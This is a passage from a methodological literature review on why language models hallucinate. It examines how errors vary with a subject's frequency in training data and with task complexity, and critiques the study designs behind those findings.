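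In the closest later work, *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger regression on the wording of 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. They used a language model to label each question for features such as rare words and complex clauses. Then they had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question, and sorted the questions into three risk levels by whether none, one to three, or four to six of the answers were hallucinated.

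Complex clauses multiplied the odds of a higher risk level by 1.76, while rare words multiplied them by only 1.10. Because there were so many questions, the standard errors of both coefficients are about 0.01, compared with at least 0.16 for GPT-4's complexity coefficient in the 2023 study. But Watson and colleagues measured the complexity of the question, not of the thing it asks about, and a question about a very obscure person may contain no rare words apart from the name. They don't cite the 2023 study, and their results neither confirm nor contradict it.

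Their results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. In the same regression, questions with more clauses had lower risk (odds ratio 0.77), as did longer questions (0.81). Yet among open-ended questions, risk rose with length. The regression that produced these odds ratios did not adjust for the dataset each question came from, so the mix of datasets may have reversed the sign for length. Du and colleagues had hoped regression would remove this kind of distortion, but it can do so only if the relevant differences between questions are among the predictors.

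*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that models' hallucination rates on questions about American court cases varied with the complexity of the task and the prominence of the case, as well as with the court, its location and the year of the decision. Complexity is again a property of the task. The rates for the most complex tasks are minimum estimates, because several of those tasks had no reference answer to check the model against.

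A replication could also improve on the separate regressions by fitting one regression to all the models' answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) does this for five models, using a logistic regression with an adjustable starting level, called a random intercept, for each model and each question. Applied to the 200 rare terms, this approach would use all 1,000 answers together while allowing for some terms being harder than others for every model. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the standard deviation of question difficulty was 2.8 on the scale of the coefficients, so a question one standard deviation harder than average had about 16 times the odds of a wrong answer. A frequency coefficient of −0.53 is small by comparison, although the two studies used different questions and the units of frequency are unknown.

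## Studies that compare frequency with errors

Du and colleagues compared rare terms only with slightly less rare ones, so an effect of frequency would have been hard to detect. Other studies cover a far wider range, from subjects found in a few dozen documents to those found in millions, but most don't measure complexity. They generally find that models make more errors about rarer subjects, though the link ranges from strong to almost absent.

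### Counts from the training corpus

The most direct approach is to count mentions in the corpus that trained the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did. Their experiment with deleted documents is still the best evidence from a realistic corpus that reducing a model's exposure to a fact lowers its accuracy on that fact. The experiment compared usual exposure with almost none and did not test smaller changes, such as deleting half of the documents about a fact.

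Zhang and colleagues tested whether corpus counts could identify individual hallucinations. They used two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on RedPajama. The models answered questions from memory in the TriviaQA and NQ-Open datasets, and questions about a supplied passage in CoQA. In the main results, any answer that did not exactly match a reference counted as a hallucination.

They scored each predictor by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If we pick one correct answer and one hallucinated answer at random, the AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives the correct answer the higher score. A useless predictor has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

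For questions answered from memory, the average count of the question's wording predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.6. For questions about a supplied passage, the count had no measurable link with correctness, which makes sense because the answer is in the passage. The probability the model gave to its own answer was a better predictor on all three datasets.

An AUROC of 0.6 can be consistent with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that BLOOM's accuracy was more than twice as high on well-documented facts as on rare ones, because a strong trend across groups can coexist with weak predictions for individual answers. Suppose a model correctly answers 25% of questions about rare facts and 55% of questions about common ones, with equal numbers of each. Using only a question's group to predict whether the answer is correct would give an AUROC of just 0.66, because many answers about common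 facts are wrong and some about rare facts are right.

Adding counts to the model's own probabilities slightly improved hallucination detection. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on sets with equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers, using either the answer's probability alone or the answer's probability, the question's probability and counts. With the added information, the best accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 71.2% to 72.8% on CoQA. On NQ-Open it rose from 64.2% to 73.3%, but accuracy there varied so much between repeated runs that the gain is uncertain.

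### The same fact from two sides

A basic weakness of comparing rare facts with common ones is that they may differ in difficulty as well as frequency. A study by He and colleagues avoided this by asking about the same fact in two directions. The footballer Diego Maradona has a much less well-known brother, Raul. They asked a model whether Diego has a sibling named Raul, and separately whether Raul has a sibling named Diego.

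The table shows how often OLMo2-32B answered "yes" when one name occurred at least 100,000 times in the corpus and the other fewer than about 1,000 times.

| Relation | Pairs | Common name first | Rare name first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 1,005 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Sibling | 1,707 | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Twinned towns | 894 | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Shared border | 12,718 | 14.7% | 14.1% |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference for any relation. The gap narrowed as the rarer name became more frequent. For siblings, it fell from 11 percentage points to less than one when the rarer name had 10,000 to 100,000 occurrences.

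The same documents mention both people whichever way the question is asked, so neither the number of those documents nor the obscurity of the fact can explain the gap. He and colleagues suggest that models mostly learn such facts in the direction from the well-known entity to the other, because the well-known entity usually comes first in sentences.

However, the test included only true statements. A model that answered "yes" more often when a question opened with a famous name would produce the same pattern, even if it had not learned more facts. False pairs, such as Diego Maradona and an invented brother, would have distinguished this bias from factual recall. The test was also lenient, because the model had up to 36 attempts at each fact, with different versions of the names, and needed only one "yes".

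### Wikipedia counts and page views

Studies of models without a public corpus have to use a proxy for frequency, such as an entity's popularity. PopQA (Mallen et al., 2022) and Head-to-Tail (Sun et al., 2023) are the two datasets that established this approach. Mallen and colleagues found that models' memory was reliable only for popular entities, and that supplying documents helped most with less popular ones. Sun and colleagues found a similar decline in reliability from popular to obscure entities across a range of models.

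In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how hallucination varied with how often entities occurred in Wikipedia. They divided the 5,000 most frequent entities into ten groups by frequency, then asked ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B to introduce about 100 entities from each group. Hallucination rose in three steps as frequency fell. It was lowest for the most frequent group, which accounted for more than 85% of all occurrences, and relatively high for most of the other groups.

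The steps are thin evidence that a model needs some minimum number of mentions to learn about an entity, because with about 100 entities in each group, chance could easily make a gradual rise look like steps. Both models showed the pattern, but they answered questions about the same entities, so a group that happened to contain difficult ones would have affected both.

The study probably understates the overall effect of rarity. All 5,000 entities are common compared with the long tail. GPT-4 also judged the claims from its own memory, and the study counted only the claims GPT-4 labelled false as hallucinations. If GPT-4 labelled more claims "unknown" for the less common entities, the study would have missed some hallucinations about them.

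### Recall of academic references

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tried to predict errors from model size and topic frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex index of research, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. They instructed the models to provide only the list, which left them little room to abstain.

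An automated service called SourceVerify searched for each reference and compared the details. A correct title earned 0.25 points, correct authors 0.20, a correct year or venue 0.15 each, and a correct digital identifier 0.25. A detail that contradicted the real paper lost the points it would have earned if correct, and the total was divided by the points available for the details given. A reference with the right title, authors and year but the wrong journal, and no identifier, would score (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.60. Another model, Kimi K2, judged whether the paper was relevant, and a partly relevant one kept half its score. Smith and colleagues call the result recall quality.

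Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four researchers ran the validation, and the agreement figures exclude Smith's ratings. SourceVerify's ratings matched those of human reviewers in 94.4% of cases, and it never accepted a fabricated paper. All 17 disagreements involved real papers that had been cited with at least one error and that the service could not confirm. If such papers were more common on obscure topics, the study would slightly overstate the effect of rarity.

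For the main analysis, Smith and colleagues used 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. They fitted the curve

quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

z = 1.48 × log10(P) + 0.46 × log10(S) − 5.19

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. It has the same shape as a logistic regression, but it predicts an average score instead of a probability.

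| Model size | Works on the topic | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.2 million | 0.26 |
| 8 billion | 32 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion | 1.2 million | 0.81 |
| 405 billion | 32 | 0.35 |

A tenfold increase in works raises z by 0.46, about as much as doubling the number of parameters. Frequency therefore has a clear but moderate effect. A large model does better on the rarest topic than a small model does on a topic with 1.2 million works.

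The curve explains 60% of the variation in quality across models and topics. Model size alone explains 42%, and the number of works adds another 18%. Differences in training probably explain much of the rest. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both have about 8 billion parameters, but Llama scored 0.32 on average and Qwen3, without its reasoning mode, only 0.05. The stated standard errors are too small because each topic appears once for every model.

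DeepSeek V4 Pro was not used to fit the curve, so its scores can help check the curve's predictions. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each word. For climate change, which has 1.2 million works, the curve predicted a score of 0.91 and the model scored 0.90. For the topic with 32 works, the curve predicted 0.56 and the model scored 0.43.

Across all 24 topics, though, the rank correlation between quality and the number of works was only 0.02 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and −0.04 for Grok 3, compared with a median of 0.55 for all 38 models. Smith and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's result to a ceiling, since a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to improve on common topics. For the strongest models, then, the contrast between the two extreme topics may be weak evidence about the topics in between.

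The curve is also unreliable far outside the range of the data. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rarest topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. The printed coefficients give about 33 trillion, and rounding error is too small to explain the difference. Even 33 trillion is about 80 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

### Signal and noise

The singleton theorems do not explain why more documents help with facts that already appear many times in the training data. Smith and colleagues offer an explanation based on how neural networks store information. A network represents each fact as a direction in a space with N dimensions. If there are more than N facts, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Retrieving one fact then also retrieves traces of others.

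For two random directions, the typical overlap is about 1/√N. Smith and colleagues treat this as a noise floor. Let s(f) be the strength of the signal from a fact with frequency f. The model can recall the fact if

s(f) > 1/√N

The noise floor is 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions and 0.005 with 40,000. A fact with a signal of 0.007 would therefore be lost in the smaller network but recoverable in the larger one. More training text about the fact could also make it recoverable in the smaller network by strengthening the signal.

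The signal-to-noise ratio is s(f) × √N. If the signal grows as a power of the fact's frequency, this frequency grows as a power of S, and N grows as a power of P, then the logarithm of the ratio is a constant plus multiples of log P and log S. This is the form of z in the fitted curve.

This account can explain why accuracy keeps rising from ten documents to ten thousand, but the curve's good fit is weak evidence for it. Smith and colleagues could not test the three assumptions separately and chose the logistic curve partly for convenience. Any theory in which larger models and more text both help, with diminishing returns, could lead to a similar curve.

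The smallest models' references were often closer to a template than to a poorly remembered paper. Eight of the nine references that Llama 3.2 1B gave on political science were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and used "Smith" in all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues suggest that such models fill in a citation format with common names when they can't recall a paper.

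### Little exposure or few papers?

The number of works on a topic is an imperfect measure of exposure because it also determines how many correct answers exist. Suppose a model can recall one in ten papers on every topic and is asked to list ten. On a topic with 1.2 million works, it could choose from about 120,000 papers. On a topic with 32 works, it could recall about three and would have to invent or misremember the other seven. Its score would be much lower on the smaller topic, even though it had the same chance of remembering each paper.

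Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their count mixes exposure with the number of facts to learn. The problem is probably less severe than in this example, because a model could earn partial credit by listing papers about school dropout in general, a topic with more than 19,000 works. It also matters less for most of the other topics, because all but two have at least 747 works, so ten references make up less than 1.5% of the literature. For these topics, the count may mainly indicate how famous the best-known papers are.

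Citation counts come closer to measuring the exposure of individual papers. The median correctly recalled reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the median fell by about 55% for each tenfold increase in model size. This fits the idea that larger models can learn from weaker signals. However, the medians pool all topics. If small models were right mostly on broad topics, where leading papers have many citations, a difference in the mix of topics could explain part of the fall.

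A better test would be to ask models for the year and first author of named papers with equal citation counts, some from large fields and some from small ones. If models did equally well on both, the number of papers in a field would matter only when a model has to produce a list.

### The medical exception

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* reports the weakest link with frequency. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found a correlation of about −0.04 between how common a medical concept was in hospital notes and how often models hallucinated its code. The conclusion that rarity no longer matters much for recent models is doubtful, however, because of how the study measured both hallucination and frequency.

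The study counted a code as a hallucination only if it did not exist in the vocabulary. When researchers marked the terms in the notes for the model, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code 45% of the time, a nonexistent code 14% of the time, and a real code for the wrong concept 41% of the time. A real code for the wrong concept is also a false statement presented as fact, so the study left out about three-quarters of the model's hallucinations in the wider sense. Rarity may affect these omitted errors more strongly.

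Nonexistent codes may even indicate partial memorization. The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit, calculated from the others, and in most settings it was wrong in more than 99% of the malformed codes. A model that has memorized most of a long code but gets one digit wrong will usually produce an invalid code. A model that has not memorized the code might instead substitute a familiar, real one, and a count of nonexistent codes would miss that error.

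The frequency measure has a similar problem, because it counts concepts and not the pairing of a concept with its code. Many of the terms with the most hallucinations were abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell. These tests appear constantly in hospital notes, but doctors have little reason to write the SNOMED code beside them. A concept can therefore be common while its pairing with the code is rare. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, another medical vocabulary. For MCV, one of these was a correct LOINC code, but another was for the size of a tumour.

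The researchers all work for Emtelligent, whose coding software is part of the comparison. They also used the company's software to relabel the test data and count the concepts, and they acknowledge that the relabelling favours their product's accuracy score. This conflict of interest is a good reason to be cautious about the product comparison, but the company has no obvious reason to want a weak frequency effect. Labelling errors could still weaken the correlation, and so could using raw counts, which a few very common concepts dominate.

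### Choosing what to say

Giordano and Razniewski also found a mixed result when they asked models for all the information they could give about a subject. In an additional experiment, they divided 600 subjects into three equal groups by the number of Wikidata statements about each. For each model, the table shows the share of its statements that were supported, then the share of the reference facts that its reply covered.

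| Wikidata statements | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 75.7% / 24.2% | 51.2% / 26.4% | 51.1% / 7.5% |
| 20 to 49 | 74.5% / 28.5% | 51.0% / 27.7% | 53.3% / 5.9% |
| 50 or more | 79.2% / 38.7% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 54.2% / 8.1% |

DeepSeek V3.2 made clearly more supported statements about popular subjects. For GPT-5.4, the difference between the least and most popular groups was only 3.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance in samples of 1,000 statements, but its coverage rose by more than half. Llama 4 Scout showed no clear effect on either measure.

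The prompt can explain much of this pattern. It suggested listing fewer facts for less popular subjects and told models to return an empty list for unknown ones. A model can therefore keep its error rate steady by listing fewer facts about obscure subjects, so its lack of knowledge appears as low coverage. Smith and colleagues' prompt required ten references on every topic, so models that lacked knowledge gave false references instead.

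The selection criteria also excluded the most obscure subjects, even from the least popular group. Each subject had to have at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

Giordano and Razniewski also asked about 100 invented entities, such as the Valdora Strait, which should have a corpus frequency close to zero. The correct response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 described 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 described 43 and Llama 4 Scout described 91. DeepSeek V3.2 produced the most false statements, averaging 45 per entity it described, compared with about 10 for GPT-5.4 and 7 for Llama 4 Scout. None of the models could have learned anything about these entities, so the differences must come from how readily each model answers and how much it writes.

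Post-training may change how errors vary with frequency. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 95%. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors each, and the post-trained models made between 560 and 2,061.

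On PopQA, errors made with near certainty were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly page views. A plausible reason is that models usually answer correctly about famous subjects and have no favoured answer for the most obscure ones. For subjects in between, they may have learned enough to favour one answer but not enough to get it right. A single correlation would understate this relationship because these errors rise and then fall as subjects become more popular.

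Zhang and colleagues found that a model's own probabilities predicted errors better than corpus counts did, but Huang and colleagues' results limit how widely this can be applied. They tested a related measure, semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Its AUROC was 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones, barely better than chance. The model's own uncertainty may therefore give users of a post-trained assistant little warning of errors.

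### Storage or recall

A model can get a rare fact wrong because it never stored the fact or because it can't recall it. The deletion experiment can't distinguish the two, because less exposure could weaken storage or recall. Calderon and colleagues tested storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without an intermediate reasoning step, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them.

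For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed pages was 5 percentage points for storage and 21 for recall. The recall gap is about four times as large, but this doesn't establish that rarity harms recall four times as much, because the two tests have very different standards. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, both of which supplied the original passage up to the fact. It counted as recalled only if the model passed all four questions about it.

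To see how much this can matter, suppose that a model has a 96% chance of passing any one test about a popular fact and an 89% chance for a rare fact, and that the tests are independent.

| Standard | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes one given test | 96% | 89% | 7 points |
| Passes at least one of two | 99.8% | 98.8% | 1 point |
| Passes all four | 85% | 63% | 22 points |

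The recall figures in this example almost match those for Gemini 3 Pro, even though rarity has the same effect on every test. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the distortion is smaller. Still, the difference between 5 and 21 points alone is not good evidence that rarity mostly affects recall.

The results with reasoning are more convincing. When allowed to reason before answering, models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that had failed both storage tests. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Each fact was a single link between two things, such as a band and the club where it first played, so there was little to work out. Reasoning probably helped the models find answers they had already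 stored.

GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when questions followed the order of the original text and 74% when they reversed it. But when the models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder. The link was therefore available in both directions, even when the models could not produce the answer unaided. A recognition test by He and colleagues did find a difference between directions, but its yes-or-no format leaves more room for a bias towards famous names.

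Smaller models also fail to store many facts. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The difference in storage rates between rare and popular facts was also much larger in Gemma 3 4B than in the strongest models.

Even when a model has stored a fact, a more common rival answer may prevent it from recalling that fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework in which an answer's share of mentions in the corpus acts as a starting preference. Suppose the right answer appears 10 times in the corpus and a wrong one appears 1,000 times, so the starting odds are 100 to 1 for the wrong answer. If the wording of a question favours the right answer by 20 to 1, the odds still favour the wrong answer by 5 to 1.

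*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) also focuses on the relative strength of competing associations instead of rarity alone. On this view, the number of times a fact is mentioned doesn't fully determine how hard it is to recall. A fact with thousands of mentions can be hard to recall if a competing association is much more common, and a rare fact can be easy if it has no competing association.

Training for longer on the same mix of text raises every count in proportion, so relative frequencies stay the same. Li and colleagues tested 11 versions of Baichuan 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved at points between 0.2 and 2.4 trillion tokens of training. Hallucination fell overall for biomedicine, science and general questions but rose for finance and education, with fluctuations during training. The declines in hallucination suggest that absolute exposure matters as well, although a single training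 run can't show how much.

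## Studies of complexity

Researchers define complexity in different ways. Some look at how simply a model can get from a subject to an answer, others at the wording of a question or the number of facts an answer has to combine. Models make more errors when they have to combine more facts, but when the subject of a question is unknown, they fabricate more on the simpler questions.

### Types of relation

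*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether some relations, such as the one between a landmark and its country, lead to more hallucination than others. It uses 3,000 questions about things that don't exist. For example, when asked what country Tedoso Hall is in, a model should respond that it doesn't know, but one model answered "United States".

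Inside a model, a long list of numbers, called a vector, represents each subject and each answer. For some relations, a single formula comes close to turning any subject's vector into the vector of its answer:

predicted answer = W × subject + b

W is a grid of numbers that recombines the entries of the subject's vector, and b is a vector that shifts the result. Both stay the same for every subject. The better such a formula works, the more linear the relation is. For each relation, Lu and colleagues fitted W and b on three-quarters of a set of real pairs, such as real landmarks and their countries, and tested the formula on the rest. The linearity score is the average of

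cos(predicted answer, true answer) − cos(subject, true answer)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if a landmark's vector had a cosine of 0.05 with its country's vector, and the formula's prediction had a cosine of 0.95 with it, the pair would score the difference, 0.90. The relation between landmarks and countries scored 0.94, and the one between stars and constellations scored 0.92. The relation between people and their fathers scored only 0.69, and the one between companies and their chief executives 0.62.

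Lu and colleagues then invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations. They counted any specific answer as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that received a specific answer. They searched Wikipedia and Wikidata for the invented names and found possible matches for only five, all superheroes. The table shows how strongly linearity correlated with the hallucination rate under the main prompt, which asked for a single short phrase. It also shows the average hallucination rate under three prompts.

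| Model | Correlation with linearity | Rate, short phrase requested | Rate, no instruction | Rate, told to say "I don't know" if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

All four models hallucinated more often on more linear relations. The squared correlations imply that linearity accounts for between a third and 70% of the variation among relations. But the estimates are imprecise because there were only 15 relations. Gemma's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.185 to 0.945.

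On questions about real subjects, the models were more accurate when the relation was more linear (not counting abstentions). Surprisingly, the relations that are simplest for a model produce both the most accurate answers about real subjects and the most fabrication about unknown ones.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation lets a model produce a plausible country for any landmark, even one it has learned nothing about. For a less linear relation, the model depends more on having stored the particular fact, and without it the model has no obvious candidate and is more likely to abstain. The models' errors about real subjects fit this account. One model named Nike, a real company, as the developer of the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting. Asked for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, a model gave "Salomon Menuhin", apparently an invented person. Wrong answers of the right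 kind were more common for linear relations. But Lu and colleagues did not alter the models' internal vectors to see whether the answers changed, so the mechanism remains a hypothesis.

When the models were prompted to say "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, hallucination almost disappeared, leaving too little variation to measure any effect of linearity. The relation seems to affect whether a model guesses when the prompt does little to encourage abstaining.

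### Other explanations for the effect of linearity

Linear relations may simply be those with few possible answers. There are only seven continents, so a model can easily guess the right one, while a father's name could be almost anything. Lu and colleagues tested this by adding measures of answer range to a regression on all four models' results. One measure was the effective number of answers, which is eight if eight answers are equally common and close to one if a single answer covers nearly every case.

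A regression on the effective number of answers, with allowances for differences between models, explained 61.4% of the variation in hallucination rates. Adding linearity raised this only to 64.6%, and its coefficient was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.088). Linearity was significant with each of the five other controls. Lu and colleagues describe as strongest the control that combines the share of the most common answer with how evenly answers are spread. But it explained only 51.6% of the variation before they added linearity, so it tested linearity less strictly than the effective number did. The p-values are probably also too small, because the regression treats 60 results as independent although they come from only 15 relations.

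The study therefore can't establish whether linearity or a small set of answers causes the fabrication. The surprising result holds either way, since a question with few possible answers is also simpler. The other half of that result is less certain, because a random guess at a continent is right more often than a random guess at a name, and Lu and colleagues did not apply the same controls to accuracy on real subjects.

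Post-training for privacy is another possible explanation for the correlation, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. A model trained to protect privacy might decline to name a private person's father but readily name the country of a landmark. However, the correlation was higher for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (0.81) than for the post-trained version.

Frequency is harder to rule out. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subjects and answers of 25 relations appeared together in the training text of OLMo models. The counts correlated at 0.82 with a related measure of linearity. In the 7-billion-parameter model, relations were almost always highly linear once their subjects and answers had appeared together at least 1,000 times on average, whether the model reached that number early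 or late in training.

Relational linearity therefore partly reflects how common a relation is. The invented subjects should all have a frequency close to zero, but the relations do not. The training text may contain millions of sentences that place a building in a country and far fewer that name someone's father. If familiarity with a relation encourages guessing, models would fabricate more about an unknown subject when the relation is common, the reverse of frequency's usual effect. Lu and colleagues did not measure how common each relation was in the models' training text.

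### Wording of the question

A question's grammar can also make it complex. Watson and colleagues included two measures of grammatical complexity in their regression on questions to GPT-4o, and the two gave opposite results. They used ordinal regression, a version of logistic regression for outcomes with more than two ordered levels, so an odds ratio above 1 means the measure is associated with a higher risk level. The table lists the method behind each measure, its odds ratio, and its rank correlation with risk, unadjusted for other features.

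| Feature | How it was measured | Odds ratio | Correlation with risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause complexity | Yes-or-no label from GPT-4o | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| Number of clauses | Count by a grammar program | 0.77 | −0.27 |
| Length | Count of tokens | 0.81 | −0.27 |
| Rare words | Yes-or-no label from GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.06 |

A researcher would conclude that complex sentences increase hallucination if they used only the label, but that they reduce it if they used only the count. The separate correlations also have opposite signs, so putting both measures in one regression did not create the disagreement. Units can't explain it either, because comparing two groups of questions rather than using a numerical scale affects the size of an odds ratio but not its direction.

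One likely cause is that some questions came with a passage containing the answer. Of these questions, 8% fell into the highest risk level, compared with 45% of open-ended questions. Watson and colleagues describe length as the combined length of the question and its context. If the grammar program also processed the passages, a high clause count would often mean that GPT-4o's prompt contained the answer.

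GPT-4o both labelled the questions for complexity and answered them, so "complex" may partly mean "confusing to GPT-4o". The labelling instructions defined complexity as several subordinate, relative or conditional clauses, but one of their examples of a complex sentence, "Although sales fell, margins improved", has only one subordinate clause.

Still, the mix of datasets does not fully explain the label's link with risk. When Watson and colleagues compared questions that were similar in their other features, datasets and formats, those labelled complex were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to be in the highest risk level. The difference was only 1 to 1.5 points for questions with rare words, but 20 to 21 points for vague questions. "Tell me about Tesla" has very simple grammar but is vague because it could refer to the company, its cars or its shares.

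These comparisons do not account for how well known the subject is or how many facts the question requires. A clause that stands in for a name adds a step of recall, so some of the label's apparent effect may come from the number of reasoning steps. The comparisons also measure wrong answers in general, not only hallucinations. Watson and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if a weighted score exceeded 0.5. A language model's verdict on the answer had a weight of 0.6, so it always decided the result, and a reply of "I don't know" would probably have counted as wrong.

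### The same reasoning about different subjects

A researcher can study rarity without changing the reasoning by asking the same kind of question about well-known and obscure subjects. Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026), in *CommonWhy*, did this with 15,000 questions that combine facts with common sense. One asks why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah as president of South Korea. Acceptable answers include that An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979, and that An is not a South Korean citizen.

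The questions come from general rules, such as the rule that people can't vote in an election held before they were born. GPT-5.1 proposed many of the rules, and two people checked them. Toroghi and colleagues then filled in the rules with people, places and events from Wikidata. They split the questions into halves by how many Wikidata statements the entities had, using the same set of rules for both halves.

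| Model | Correct, popular entities | Correct, long-tail entities | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 39.2% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% | 0.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% | 0.6 |

Every model did slightly better on popular entities. With 7,500 questions in each half, chance could easily produce a gap of 1.5 points, so the results for DeepSeek-V3.2 and o3 are compatible with no effect. Even on popular entities, the models failed on 31–58% of questions, so most of their failures must have causes other than low popularity. The scores do not separate faulty reasoning from missing facts.

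Some of the gap may come from how Toroghi and colleagues collected the accepted answers. Annotators checked each entity's Wikidata facts for further valid explanations and added them. For example, Katarina Barley, a German politician who also holds British citizenship, would need no visa to visit the UK for at least three reasons. Entities with more facts probably have more accepted answers, so they are easier to answer correctly. Some rules may also appear more often in one half than in the other, even though both halves use the same set.

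The scores in the table measure correctness, so they do not distinguish hallucinations from abstentions. Toroghi and colleagues measured factual support with FActScore and found more unsupported claims about long-tail entities. But they checked only answers already judged correct, and hallucinations are probably most common in the wrong ones.

### The number of reasoning steps

*MINTQA* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) varies both the number of steps in a question and the popularity of each fact. Its 17,887 questions on popular and unpopular knowledge take one to four steps. A two-step question might ask for the highest point in the country that hosted the 2010 Winter Olympics. Popular facts appear at least 50 times in Wikipedia, and unpopular ones fewer than 10 times.

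GPT-4o answered 77.8% of the one-step questions correctly from memory, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 50.4%. Accuracy was much lower on longer questions, at 20.0% for three steps and 16.4% for four, but the paper doesn't name a model for these figures, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's. Low accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean frequent hallucination, because the models often responded "I don't know".

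Accuracy would fall with more steps even if models combined facts without error. If a model had an independent 78% chance of recalling each fact, it would recall all the facts for 47% of three-step questions and 37% of four-step ones. More steps also make it more likely that at least one fact is rare. If half of all facts were unpopular and questions drew on facts at random, 50% of one-step questions and 94% of four-step questions would depend on at least one unpopular fact. Pooling all questions with the same number of steps therefore confounds the effect of complexity with that of rarity.

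In this dataset, one kind of complexity also falls as another rises. The answers to the one-step questions contain 3,398 different words, while those to the four-step questions contain only 210. There are about half as many four-step questions, but this can explain only a small part of the difference. Long chains of reasoning may tend to end at a few common answers, such as countries, which would make guessing easier.

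*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) examined the reasoning itself and found that, for most models, completely correct reasoning became less common as the number of required steps rose. On four-step questions, the most common error in several models was to continue past the required steps and bring in irrelevant information. This happened in 73% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Irrelevant information may still be true, so these reasoning errors are not necessarily hallucinations.

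Writing out reasoning steps before answering can help a model even when the question is simple. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off. As in Calderon and colleagues' study, reasoning improved recall on short factual questions. In one of the two datasets, about 90% of the questions required a single step. The more complex questions did not benefit more, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

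Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and then correctly answered Birendra. Related facts seem to help a model recall the one it needs. Some of the benefit did not depend on the content of the reasoning. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one dataset rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%.

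However, each fact a model writes down can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 reasoning attempts per question. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

| Dataset | All intermediate facts correct | At least one false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

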